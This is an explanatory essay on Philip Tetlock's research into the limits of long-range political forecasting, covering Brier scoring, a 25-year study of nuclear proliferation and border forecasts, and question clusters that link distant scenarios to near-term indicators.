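# Philip Tetlock on the limits of long-range forecasting and how to extend them

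## What Tetlock claims about forecasting beyond a few years

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has spent about forty years measuring how accurately people predict political and economic events. He is best known for two projects. For the first, he collected thousands of forecasts from experts between 1984 and 2004, and he reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The second, the Good Judgment Project, competed in a contest that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The term superforecaster comes from this project, where it described the roughly 2 percent of volunteers with the best records.

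Tetlock's statements about forecasting beyond a few years vary, though people often cite him for the view that nobody can foresee world affairs more than about five years ahead. At different times he has said that experts' accuracy falls close to chance by five years, that there is no evidence of skill at ten, and that his best-known study could not settle the matter. The question matters for long-range planning. In EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, a public conversation from 2019, he remarked that if people cannot forecast very much, it is unclear what a long-range plan is a plan for.

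### Two projects with mostly short horizons

The first project grew out of an argument about the Soviet Union. In 1984 American liberals feared that the Reagan administration would push Moscow toward a harder line, while conservatives thought the Soviet system could not change. Neither camp foresaw Gorbachev's reforms, and afterwards nearly everyone explained them without changing their own views. Tetlock, newly tenured at Berkeley, began to record experts' forecasts, starting with specialists on the Soviet Union.

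The experts gave probabilities for the possible futures of several countries, some inside their speciality and some outside it. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser's 2019 review for the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, describes a typical question, which asked whether a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over the next five years. The answers covered every possibility, so Tetlock could work out how a random guesser, which he liked to call a dart-throwing chimpanzee, would do. The horizon, meaning the time between making a forecast and learning the answer, ran from 1 year to 25. When the book came out, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due, so the published scores rest almost entirely on horizons of one to five years.

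The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, made shorter-range forecasts. It competed in a forecasting tournament, in which people give probabilities for precisely worded questions and organisers score the forecasts once the answers are known. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, sponsored the tournament. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, five teams and a control group answered hundreds of questions, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10 and 90 percent. Tetlock told the EA Global audience that the longest forecasts were for 18 to 24 months ahead and that most were for 12 months ahead or less.

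### Scoring a probability

The usual measure in this research is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gives an event 90 percent scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it does not. Perfect foresight earns 0, and saying 50 percent every time earns 0.25. (IARPA used the original form of the score, which adds the squared gaps for "yes" and "no" and so doubles all these figures.)

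Because the score squares each error, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70 percent likely and forecasts 70 percent has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Forecasting 100 percent instead raises the expected score to 0.30, which is worse.

A good Brier score depends on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so about 70 percent of the things a well-calibrated person calls 70 percent likely occur. Discrimination, which Tetlock also calls resolution, means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not. He explained the difference with Seattle's weather in *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*, a 2019 interview with Robert Wiblin for 80,000 Hours. Suppose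 it rains there on 60 percent of days. This is the base rate, the frequency of an event in a comparable set of cases. A forecaster who says 60 percent every morning has perfect calibration but no discrimination, and scores 0.24 on average. One who says 95 percent before wet days and 5 percent before dry ones scores 0.0025.

The distinction between calibration and discrimination matters for long horizons because a cautious forecaster can stay well calibrated at any distance by predicting the base rate. As the horizon lengthens, forecasters know less about the particular case, so they become worse at discriminating between events that will happen and events that won't.

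### The claim, from 2012 to 2024

Tetlock stated the pessimistic view in a 2012 *Foreign Policy* article, written with the political scientist Michael Horowitz and excerpted in The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012). They discussed the US National Intelligence Council, which publishes reports on world politics 15 to 20 years ahead. On questions five years out, they wrote, "most experts perform only marginally better than dart-throwing chimps", and they invited readers to imagine trying 15 or 20. But they also urged agencies to make numerical long-range forecasts and score them, an investment that "may span decades", as quoted in Farnam Street's *The truth is that prediction is hard often impossible*. This advice suggests that they did not consider the result a foregone conclusion.

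The wording most people remember comes from *Superforecasting* (2015), where Tetlock and Gardner wrote that experts in the first project beat chance most easily one year ahead, and that accuracy fell over longer horizons, "approaching the dart-throwing-chimpanzee level three to five years out". In a later passage, which Muehlhauser quotes in his review for Open Philanthropy, they go further and say there is "no evidence that geopolitical or economic forecasters can predict anything ten years ...", apart from the very obvious and the occasional lucky hit. They add that in the first project "the accuracy of expert predictions declined toward chance five years out".

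Muehlhauser checked the scores behind that last sentence and found the decline smaller than he had assumed. In the table, "short-term" means one to two years, and "long-term" usually means three to five, though a few forecasts are longer.

| Forecasts in the 2005 book | Calibration (lower is better) | Discrimination (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, short-term | .023 | .027 |
| Experts, long-term | .026 | .021 |
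| Non-experts, short-term | .024 | .023 |
| Non-experts, long-term | .020 | .021 |

By the book's conversion, experts' probabilities missed the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points at short range and 16 at long range. Their forecasts accounted for about 16 percent of the variation in outcomes at short range and 13 percent at long range. A forecaster with no ability to distinguish events that happen from those that don't would account for none, so the experts lost about a fifth of a small advantage. Non-experts' calibration improved at long range. Pooling three-year and five-year forecasts may hide a steeper drop at five years. Still, experts seem to have come close to chance at long range partly because they were not far above it at short range.

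Forecasters can also be compared with simple extrapolation algorithms, such as "predict no change" or "predict the most recent rate of change". In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) told a small group that on five-year questions it was very hard for anyone to do appreciably better than chance, and that those who managed it did no better than these algorithms. For example, someone can be right far more often than a random guesser about whether a border will move, and still be no more accurate than a rule that always predicts it will stay put.

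In 2017, in 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock called it a "somewhat dangerous misreading" to use the 2005 book to justify ignoring experts on Brexit. The clearest revision came in 2024, when Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues wrote in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that the first project had not shown experts to be no better than chimpanzees. Nor had it shown that forecasting beyond three or five years is futile, they wrote, because it "presented no data bearing directly on that controversy." They added that accuracy had fallen at different rates depending on the region, the period and the thing being forecast.

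That sentence separates the claim that nobody has measured forecasting skill at ten or twenty years from the claim that no such skill exists. The earlier statements don't distinguish the two. The first claim was nearly true in 2015, since Tetlock had hardly any ten-year results, but a lack of results cannot establish the second. The 2015 passage moves from the first to the second when it reports no evidence of foresight at ten years and then explains the limits on prediction as the natural consequence of how complex systems behave. That explanation may well be right, but it is a theoretical argument and needs support other than the lack of results.

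### Shuffling the deck

Tetlock argues that chance compounds. He likes to illustrate this with a result from Persi Diaconis, a Stanford statistician and former magician, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman brought up at the Tetlock class in 2015. A new deck of cards comes in perfect order. After one proper shuffle, much of that order survives, and someone who knows the starting arrangement can still guess well. After about seven shuffles, that knowledge is practically worthless. Tetlock told 80,000 Hours that the world does not get a full shuffle every day or even every year, and that there are "substantial pockets of stability". But far enough ahead, even the best possible forecast will be very close to chance.

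This reasoning implies a short forecasting horizon for some subjects and a long one for others, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a country is always in one of two conditions and has a fixed chance *c* of switching each year. A forecaster who knows today's condition and predicts the same condition *t* years from now will be right with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2*c*)^*t*. If *c* is 20 percent, that probability is 80 percent after one year, 54 percent after five and barely above 50 percent after ten. If *c* is 1 percent, it is still 80 percent after 25 years.

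Real history is less regular, because small events sometimes have very large effects. Tetlock and Gardner give the example of Mohamed Bouazizi, a Tunisian fruit seller who set himself on fire on December 17, 2010, after police confiscated his scales and insulted him. The protests that followed drove out Tunisia's president within a month and then spread across the Arab world. A well-informed observer could have called the region a powder keg that morning, or in any of the previous twenty years. Knowing the underlying conditions gave some sense of the risk but almost none of the timing.

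Tetlock borrows another example from Kahneman. Hitler, Stalin and Mao each had about an even chance, at conception, of being a girl, and no woman could have risen to lead any of their parties in that period. A twentieth century with none of the three was therefore as likely beforehand, at one in eight, as the one that happened. Some historians reply that Germany after 1918 would have found another extremist, or that Leninism would have produced another Stalin, and nobody can rerun the century to check. "I don't think we know how common butterfly effects are", Tetlock told Wiblin. The shuffling argument shows that foresight must run out at some point, but finding that point requires an estimate of how common butterfly effects are, which he does not claim to have.

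He also allows exceptions. He thinks astronomers are probably right that the sun will make Earth uninhabitable in a few billion years, because the laws involved are well understood and little can disturb the outcome. At EA Global he said that people can predict some distant things when they have "a very strong science base", and he cited climate and, to a lesser degree, population, where he finds the spread of expert estimates surprisingly wide. Politics and economics are harder to predict. For the many questions in between, Tetlock and colleagues offered an analogy in 2024. A structural engineer cannot tell you the year in which a house will slide down a hill, but can estimate how fast the risk grows given the slope, the soil and the depth of the foundations.

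### Beckstead's objection

The philosopher Nick Beckstead thinks Tetlock is too pessimistic about the best forecasters, an objection Wiblin put to Tetlock in the 80,000 Hours interview. Superforecasters do not owe their results to knowledge of one field. In the IARPA tournament, they did better than other people on nearly every subject, from Arctic sea ice to Colombian drug gangs to the gap between Spanish and German bond yields. Since their advantage carries over so widely, the natural guess is that it carries over to longer horizons too, even before there are data to prove it.

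Tetlock agreed that the winners must have some general ability, since nobody can be expert in more than one or two of those topics, but he said that general ability cannot recover information that no longer exists. He would not expect superforecasters to do a very good job a generation out, let alone a century. He allowed that they might keep an edge at five to ten years, but an "increasingly small" one. Wiblin suggested that although no one can name the British prime minister of fifty years from now, one might do a little better than chance on which party will govern, and perhaps a lot better on the speed of computer chips, where there is a long trend to extend. Tetlock agreed that this was true "for some things".

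Beckstead and Tetlock disagree less than they seem to, because Beckstead is talking about whether the same people would still come out ahead, and Tetlock about how far ahead they would be. They can both be right, just as the best card-guesser after six shuffles is still the best but hardly beats anyone. Whether the lead at ten years is big enough to be useful is still an open question that only measurement can settle.

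Some of Tetlock's other remarks give reason not to extrapolate too freely from the forecasting record. In a 2017 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that the transfer of calibration training between subjects, such as from poker hands to interest rates, was modest, though not zero. When Wiblin asked him in 2019 which of his findings was most likely to fall apart, he answered that "when you hit historical discontinuity, I'm not sure there are superforecasters". A twenty-year forecast is much more likely to encounter a discontinuity than a six-month one. Beckstead's case rests on tests from 2011 to 2015, which Tetlock conceded may have been calmer than other periods.

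### Why there are so few scores

The obvious way to assess long-range forecasting is to check old forecasts against what happened. Muehlhauser tried this for Open Philanthropy, which makes grants whose value may depend on events a decade or more away, but he learned very little. He lists several obstacles.

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. A 1964 study predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't say how accurate they had to be to count as reliable. Other forecasts are precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the US population aged 14 and over at about 232 million by 2000. One of the two sources available for checking it counted people aged 15 and over, and the two sources disagreed substantially. Forecasters also seldom stated probabilities, so their calibration can't be judged. Being right 50 percent of the time is excellent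 calibration for someone who claimed 50 percent confidence but very poor calibration for someone who claimed 90 percent.

The subtlest problem is judging how difficult the forecasts were. A forecaster can build an accurate record from easy predictions, such as that world population will exceed five billion in ten years. To tell whether a forecast took skill, a researcher needs a baseline, such as a poll of educated people taken at the time or a straight-line projection of the trend, and for most old forecasts neither exists. Few of the forecasters had much reason to care about accuracy either, since hardly anyone planned to check their forecasts later.

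Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of more than 400 long-range forecasts and found it hard to learn from as well. The study treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. A 1975 statement about which antennas would make up the deep-space stations in 1985 was therefore scored as 13 years off, because the arrangement already existed in 1972. He advised against drawing major conclusions from the results. The better approach is to set well-designed questions now and wait, which takes at least ten years per experiment. He wrote that Tetlock's two projects came closest to what he wanted, but that neither had focused on long horizons.

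### Accuracy by horizon

There is a fair amount of data on forecasts made days to a few years ahead. The Good Judgment Project's unpublished final report to IARPA contained a chart that Muehlhauser reproduced with permission in the Open Philanthropy review. It plots a measure of discrimination called AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had received a higher probability than a randomly chosen event that did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Just before questions closed, ordinary forecasters and superforecasters both scored close to 1. About 375 days before closing, ordinary forecasters scored roughly 0.5, while superforecasters scored well above that and about the same as they did 125 days before closing.

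Tetlock and Muehlhauser interpret this evidence differently. The main point at Tetlock's 2015 class was that superforecasters did about as well 400 days ahead as regular forecasters did 80 days ahead, with a warning that forecasts would get worse further out. Muehlhauser looked at the flat stretch between 125 and 375 days and judged it at least compatible with superforecasters' accuracy declining "fairly slowly" over longer horizons. Both interpretations rely on forecasts made little more than a year ahead. It is also puzzling that ordinary forecasters in the tournament had no measurable discrimination at one year, when experts and non-experts in the 2005 book still had some at three to five. The two projects used different measures, but their questions also differed because IARPA's organisers had thrown out the easy ones, and how far ahead skill lasts depends heavily on what people are asked.

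Public forecasting websites show how badly that can mislead. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the pseudonymous writer niplav analysed about 44,000 forecasts from PredictionBook, where hobbyists post and judge predictions informally, and about 48,000 data points from Metaculus, a more tightly run site that published only a running median of its users' forecasts. The horizons ranged from a day to ten years. Across all forecasts, the correlation between horizon and Brier score was close to zero (0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook). When niplav averaged the forecasts on each question and compared the questions, those that took longer to resolve had very slightly better scores on both sites, though the difference on Metaculus could easily be due to chance.

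This is more likely to be because people ask different kinds of questions about the distant future than because it is as easy to predict as next week. Suppose the ten-year questions on a site mostly concern dramatic events that happen 5 percent of the time. A user who answers 5 percent to all of them, with no insight into any, will average a Brier score of 0.0475. Suppose the one-month questions are close contests, and a skilled user picks a favourite in each, gives it an 80 percent chance, and is right four times in five. That user will average 0.16, more than three times worse, despite knowing far more.

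Comparing forecasts made on the same question at different times removes most of this distortion. When niplav did this, forecasts made closer to the answer were generally more accurate on both sites, as expected. But estimates of when accuracy would fall to chance varied enormously. For PredictionBook as a whole, the estimate was 18 years with one type of curve and 75 days with another. Fitting the first type to each question separately gave an average of around 10²¹ years, many times the age of the universe. The data stop at ten years and become sparse well before that, so they can't show when accuracy would reach chance. Measuring that requires forecasters to answer the same questions at several horizons, and a researcher to wait for the outcomes. Tetlock had put a few such questions to experts in 1988 and 1997, asking about 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, and the last of the 25-year outcomes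 became known in 2022.

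## A test of expert forecasts over 25 years

The 25-year questions were a sideline of Tetlock's first project. Few people expected anyone to forecast skillfully that far ahead, so he asked the questions only when he had the chance and gave forecasters little time to think. Thirteen people answered in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues published the scores in 2024.

### What the forecasters had to predict

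In both years, forecasters considered 21 potential nuclear powers, nearly all of them countries. They estimated the probability that each would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons, and prove it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible changes to the world map. Some were secessions, such as part of Canada or Spain breaking away, and others were changes to the border between two countries, such as Russia and Ukraine.

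Tetlock calls borders and nuclear status slow-motion variables because they rarely change. He and his colleagues chose them to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. Asking who will be the American president in 25 years would favour sceptics, since hardly anyone could answer correctly, and asking whether Iceland will build a nuclear bomb would be too easy to test skill. The researchers wanted things that change in 5 to 25 percent of cases over 25 years and whose causes experts partly understand. Some sceptics had called long-range political forecasting impossible, and success on even one subject would show that this claim was too strong.

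India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists and India only on the first, so these three countries account for five "yes" answers out of 42, or 12 percent. Nine of the 40 map changes, or 23 percent, happened.

Four of the 1988 forecasters counted as nuclear specialists because they said much of their career had involved nuclear weapons, strategy or proliferation. In 1997, 11 people rated themselves as nuclear specialists and nine as specialists on borders and secession. Under the form's instructions, they were to claim a specialty only if they had written on the subject. The others were highly educated generalists.

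### The scores

The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The base-rate forecast assigns every candidate the same probability, equal to the share that actually changed by that date. This benchmark is hard to beat because nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known that share.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status: specialists | .02 | .03 | .05 |
| Nuclear status: non-specialists | .03 | .06 | .08 |
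| Nuclear status: base-rate forecast | .02 | .09 | .10 |
| Nuclear status: always "no change" | .02 | .10 | .12 |
| Borders: specialists | .06 | .07 | .15 |
| Borders: non-specialists | .06 | .07 | .15 |
| Borders: base-rate forecast | .09 | .11 | .17 |
| Borders: always "no change" | .10 | .13 | .23 |
| Either subject: always 50% | .25 | .25 | .25 |

At 25 years, nuclear specialists did better than non-specialists, who did better than the base-rate forecast. Specialists gave an average chance of 72 percent to the countries that went on to test a weapon and 9 percent to those that didn't, while non-specialists gave 52 and 13 percent. Across all three horizons, when specialists put a country's chances above 50 percent, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for non-specialists.

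Specialists had no such advantage in forecasting borders. Their accuracy scores matched those of non-specialists to two decimal places at every time horizon, and at 25 years both groups were only slightly more accurate than the base-rate forecast.

### Whether accuracy fell toward chance

Tetlock and colleagues estimated that raw error grew with each additional year of horizon by about 0.005 on borders and 0.002 on nuclear status. These figures imply that error grew 2.5 times as fast on borders, but both have only one significant figure, so the true ratio could be anywhere from just under 2 to nearly 4.

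Some of that growth came from the questions becoming harder, not from forecasters knowing less. The questions asked whether something would happen *within* a period, and more things happen in 25 years than in five. When a share *p* of the events happen, a forecaster who knows only that share scores *p*(1 − *p*). For the questions on borders, that score is 0.10 × 0.90, or 0.09, at five years and 0.225 × 0.775, or 0.17, at 25.

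Whether the border forecasters were "falling toward chance" therefore depends on which comparison is used. The figures below are differences between the rounded scores in the table, so each could be off by about 0.01.

- Compared with always saying 50 percent, their lead shrank from 0.19 at five years to 0.10 at 25.
- Compared with the base-rate forecast, it went from 0.03 to 0.04 and then down to 0.02.
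- Compared with always saying "no change", it grew, from 0.04 to 0.06 to 0.08.

Beating a guess of 50 percent is easy when events are rare, because answering "no" to every question also beats it at all three horizons. Comparing forecasts with the base rate is a better test of whether people could tell one case from another, and by that test the border forecasters had lost much of their advantage by year 25.

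Nuclear specialists, by contrast, had no lead over the base-rate forecast at five years but led by 0.06 at ten and 0.05 at 25. Only one of the 42 candidates, Pakistan on the 1997 list, tested a weapon within five years. Forecasting 2 percent for every candidate was enough to score 0.02, which left very little room for improvement. The specialists gave Pakistan a 58 percent chance on average, but small errors on the other countries cancelled out the gain. Their leads at ten and 25 years therefore don't mean that they saw the distant future more clearly than the near future.

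AUC measures discrimination, with guessing scoring 0.5, and it avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how common the events are. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to three commentaries on the study, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) reported that nuclear specialists' AUC fell only from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, while non-specialists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.75, a real loss but still well above guessing.

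### Why expertise helped on one subject

In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, one of the three commentaries, the political scientist Paul Poast suggested that building a bomb is technical enough that well-informed newspaper readers can miss important things and tend to overestimate how easy it is. Border disputes are more common and take less technical knowledge to follow, so specialists have less of an advantage there.

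Another commentator, Daniel Treisman, argued that expertise pays off when the causes of an event are neither so regular that everyone can see the pattern nor so irregular that nobody can. Nuclear programmes fall between these extremes because a state needs certain materials, money and motives, while borders move for too many different reasons for anyone to see a pattern. Etel Solingen, the third, thought that generalists had relied on a then-popular theory that threatened states eventually arm themselves. The forecasts fit her explanation fairly well. Over 25 years, non-specialists gave Saudi Arabia 14 percent, Japan 10 percent and Taiwan 7 percent, while specialists gave them 6, 5 and 1 percent. But on Iran, specialists gave the higher figure, 52 percent against 46.

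*Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) surveyed predictions made since the start of the Cold War and found that most overestimated how quickly nuclear weapons would spread. Independent experts were more prone to this error than intelligence agencies. Tetlock's specialists also overestimated the spread at 25 years, but only by about four percentage points on average. They may have done better because he promised them anonymity, so they had little to gain by sounding an alarm. These 15 or so people may also have been better forecasters than their profession as a whole, or luckier.

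### How risk adds up over time

Forecasting the same event over several horizons requires arithmetic that people often get wrong. If an event has a probability *f* of happening in each period, and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* periods is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. A 1 percent annual risk of nuclear war becomes a 63.4 percent risk over a century. A 20 percent risk over five years becomes 36 percent over ten and 67 percent over 25.

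If a risk is 20 percent over five years, adding it up gives 40 percent over ten years and 100 percent over 25, which is too high. Keeping it at 20 percent for the longer periods is too low. Tetlock and colleagues used each person's five-year forecast to calculate what the longer forecasts should have been. The results of the compounding formula differed from people's actual longer forecasts by 8 percentage points on average, and the results of simple addition differed by 10. Most people who began at 10 percent or more raised their estimates by less than the formula required, and the nuclear specialists came closest to it. The overall fit is less impressive than it sounds, though, because 65 percent of all the forecasts were zero, and both methods turn a five-year forecast of zero into zero at every later date.

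Raising an estimate slowly isn't always a mistake, either. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that a country has a serious weapons programme, with a 40 percent risk of success every five years, and an even chance that it has none. The five-year risk is 20 percent, as before. But the 25-year risk is only 46 percent, because waiting longer makes no difference if the country has no programme. The formula gives 67 percent because it assumes a known, constant risk. The researchers acknowledge that the real risk may rise or fall over time, although they doubt that this explains the results for 1997 to 2022.

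### Projecting accuracy beyond 25 years

Tetlock and colleagues also fitted a curve to the scores at 5, 10 and 25 years and extended it to 100 years. On border questions, the projected error reaches 0.25 just after year 50, which is the score for always guessing 50 percent. On nuclear status questions, the projected error stays below 0.25 for the full century for both specialists and non-specialists, but it rises more slowly for specialists.

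This is weak evidence about when foresight runs out, because the curve is based on only three horizons and small differences between their scores change the estimate a lot. The same type of curve drawn through just the rounded 10- and 25-year border scores crosses at about 50 years, while one drawn through the 5- and 25-year scores crosses at about 68.

The shape of the curve is a bigger problem. It starts at zero error and rises toward 1, the score of someone who is always certain and always wrong, so it must eventually cross 0.25 whatever the data look like. Forecasters who knew nothing could keep their error at 0.25 by always answering 50 percent. The questions would also become easier again at very long range, since almost any disputed border is likely to move within 500 years. The researchers said that optimists would need a theory of what makes some things predictable, and that extending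 a curve was not enough.

### How much the data can support

The nuclear result comes from very few events. Because the horizons are nested, a weapons test in the first year counts as a "yes" at 5, 10 and 25 years. Four of the five "yes" answers at 25 years were already "yes" at ten. The fifth was North Korea's test in 2006, 18 years after the 1988 forecasts, and only four specialists had made a forecast about North Korea in that round. Apart from that test, forecasters scored well on the period after year ten by giving low probabilities to countries that stayed non-nuclear. The border questions test long-range foresight better in this respect, because four of the nine changes came after year ten. Specialists had no advantage on those questions.

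The statistics also make the nuclear result look firmer than it is. The researchers measured the specialists' advantage as an effect size of 0.40, meaning that the average gap between the two groups' scores was 0.40 times the typical variation in that gap. They used 126 pairs of scores, one for each candidate, year and horizon. But these are 42 questions counted three times, once per horizon, and many of the same countries appear in both 1988 and 1997.

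The probability scale had only 11 points, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Someone who thought an event had a 3 percent chance was instructed to round down to 0. This rounding has little effect on Brier scores but a large effect on logarithmic scores, which penalize a forecaster by −ln(*f*) when an event given probability *f* happens. The penalty is infinite when *f* is zero, so the researchers had to replace every zero with 1 percent before they could use logarithmic scoring.

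The researchers acknowledged that they had picked predictable subjects and that the period turned out to be fairly calm. But most participants finished the whole nuclear list in about an hour, without training or discussion, so the scores may understate what specialists could do with more time.

### A nuclear war would have reversed one result

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. On average, nuclear specialists gave 5 percent for the next ten years and 11 percent for the next 25, while the others gave 13 and 18 percent. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better over the two horizons combined, with 0.01 against 0.06.

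Tetlock and colleagues then rescored the forecasts as if a nuclear war had broken out. If the war had started between 1997 and 2007, specialists would have scored 0.85 and non-specialists 0.73. If it had started between 2007 and 2022, the scores would have been 0.40 and 0.37. Forecasters who give a disaster a lower probability score better as long as it doesn't happen. No one can tell from a single run of history whether the specialists judged the risk correctly or were lucky.

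The researchers recommend logarithmic scoring for such questions because it heavily penalizes forecasters who dismiss a catastrophe that then occurs, but it can't make up for the lack of repeated trials. The specialists' better record also doesn't help in judging the more distant risk, because the two groups' forecasts converged. They gave 29 and 30 percent for the first 50 years, and 40 and 42 percent for the first 100, which end in 2097.

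Other changes to history would have made less difference. If Iran had built a bomb after 2008, the specialists' effect size on the nuclear-status questions would have risen from 0.40 to 0.43. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had followed, the effect size would have fallen to 0.36.

### Sceptics, optimists and their bets

The study was designed to test two positions against each other, which the researchers call radical scepticism and moderate meliorism. Sceptics hold that nobody can detect butterfly effects in time, and that any apparent skill at long-range forecasting is luck. Meliorists think that some parts of the world return to a stable course after a disturbance, so careful people can improve their forecasts of them.

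The best-known sceptic is Nassim Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan*. In 2022 he and his co-authors called superforecasting a "masquerade" because they thought it used tournaments to assess extreme risks. In *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied that the tournaments were never meant for that. They conceded that the benefits of superforecasting methods probably shrink toward zero as events become rarer, and that nobody knows how quickly. But they argued that precaution also depends on probabilities, even if people don't state them. Someone who wants to guard against genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider has to decide which frightening stories are too unlikely to act on.

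They illustrated the value of accuracy with a hypothetical example based on tournament results. To catch 84 percent of real threats, a decision-maker relying on superforecasters would have to accept false alarms in half of the cases where there was no threat. With ordinary forecasters, the figure would be 67 percent. Better forecasts reduce the number of false alarms needed to catch the same share of threats, but decision-makers still have to judge how many are worth tolerating.

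Tetlock and colleagues worried that both sides could explain away almost any result, and proposed that the two sides make bets before the next study. Sceptics might predict that expertise has an effect size of 0 beyond five years, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Optimists might predict 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The observed effect size for nuclear status, 0.40, is four standard deviations from the sceptics' prediction and 1.33 from the optimists'. If both predictions are normal curves, the height of each at 0.40 is proportional to *e*^(−*z*²/2) divided by the standard deviation, where *z* is the number of standard deviations. This gives 0.0034 for the sceptics and 2.74 for the optimists, which favours the optimists by roughly 800 to 1.

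Those odds are far too high because they treat 0.40 as an exact measurement. If the two predictions are about the true effect, and the 126 pairs of scores carry ordinary sampling error, the odds drop to about 30 to 1. Counting each of the 42 questions only once lowers them to about 5 to 1. The 0.40 also includes five-year forecasts, which the sceptics' bet leaves out. The same calculation for borders, where non-specialists did better by an insignificant 0.08, favours the sceptics by about 6 to 1. The researchers already knew the results when they made up both bets to show how the method would work.

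Sceptics would still have good reason not to concede, because the researchers chose the questions to make success likely. Specialists had an advantage on only one of the two subjects, nuclear weapons, and that subject could be an exception. The researchers answer that nuclear specialists still did better when they counted only the harder cases, such as the three countries that tested weapons. Picking cases by their outcome favours whoever gave higher probabilities, but the specialists also stayed ahead when the researchers added Iran, and then other states that monitoring agencies were watching.

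They accept the complaint about the choice of questions and suggest an adversarial collaboration, a joint study whose terms both sides agree in advance, in which each side would nominate hard but fair questions for the other. Reviewers would then grade each side on how readily it dismissed awkward results and whether it proposed new tests. Sceptics who kept repeating that the questions were too easy would get low grades for dismissing results, perhaps low enough to be disqualified, and so would optimists who denied that the choice of questions mattered. Sceptics who helped design a fairer set would earn credit for proposing new tests, even if they still expected the experts to fail.

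## Judging distant scenarios by near-term signs

Scoring a forecast after 25 years doesn't help anyone who has to plan now. Tetlock's alternative is the question cluster, a set of short-range questions whose answers bear on one large, distant question. He told an EA Global audience in 2019 that clusters would let people find out within a human timescale how accurate they were. Forecasters would only have to predict events a few months or years away, which some people do well. Someone would still have to judge whether those events indicate anything about the distant future, and that judgment is harder to check.

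### How a question cluster works

Forecasting tournaments need questions with clear answers, which excludes most of what leaders want to know. *Future Indices*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes this as a measurement problem. Nobody can score a forecast that China will threaten American interests in the coming decades, because people disagree about what counts as a threat or an interest.

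In *A Better Crystal Ball* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2020), Tetlock and the strategic-foresight consultant J. Peter Scoblic explain that a forecasting question must pass the "clairvoyance test". Someone who could see the future should be able to answer it without asking what it means. "Will I fall in love?" fails the test, and "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes.

A full cluster takes five steps:

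1. Planners imagine several distinct futures.
2. Specialists name indicators, meaning events that would show up early on the way to each future.
3. For each indicator, the specialists estimate a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the event is if that future is coming than if it isn't.
4. Forecasters give probabilities for the indicators, and organisers score them once the answers come in.
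5. Analysts update the odds of each future.

The last step uses Bayes' rule, which multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio to get the new odds. An event with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, because it is equally likely either way.

### The case for joining scenarios to forecasts

Scoblic and Tetlock start from Tetlock's pessimistic view of forecasts three to five years out. Scenario planning looks much further ahead, but its practitioners decline to give probabilities. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, developed the technique during the Cold War. Nobody had experienced nuclear war between two armed powers, so he wanted to use imagined histories in place of real ones.

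Scenario planning can leave planners with too many futures to prepare for. In 2020 RAND published four scenarios for China in 2050, ranging from "triumphant" to "imploding", and no government can prepare equally for all of them. Vivid stories can also distort people's sense of the odds. People may think a war with China that starts in the Taiwan Strait is more likely than a war with China from any cause, which is impossible because the second includes the first.

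For the triumphant scenario, Scoblic and Tetlock suggested three questions. Would China control Itu Aba, an island in the South China Sea held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020? Would its economy grow by more than 10 percent in 2023? When would its state television network overtake Voice of America's weekly audience in Africa? China did not take the island, and its official growth rate for 2023 was about 5 percent. The audience comparison has become a poor sign of China's rise because the US government made deep cuts to Voice of America in 2025.

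Forecasts on such questions can be useful before anything happens. If forecasters raise the chance of China controlling the island from 10 to 20 percent, the US Navy learns something at once. But the probability of the distant scenario should hardly change. Suppose analysts give a triumphant China a 10 percent chance and think control of the island is twice as likely in that scenario as in any other. The new forecast should raise their estimate for that scenario to only about 10.9 percent, assuming that whatever changed the forecasters' minds has no other bearing on China's rise. Only a whole cluster of forecasts moving the same way would justify a change of strategy.

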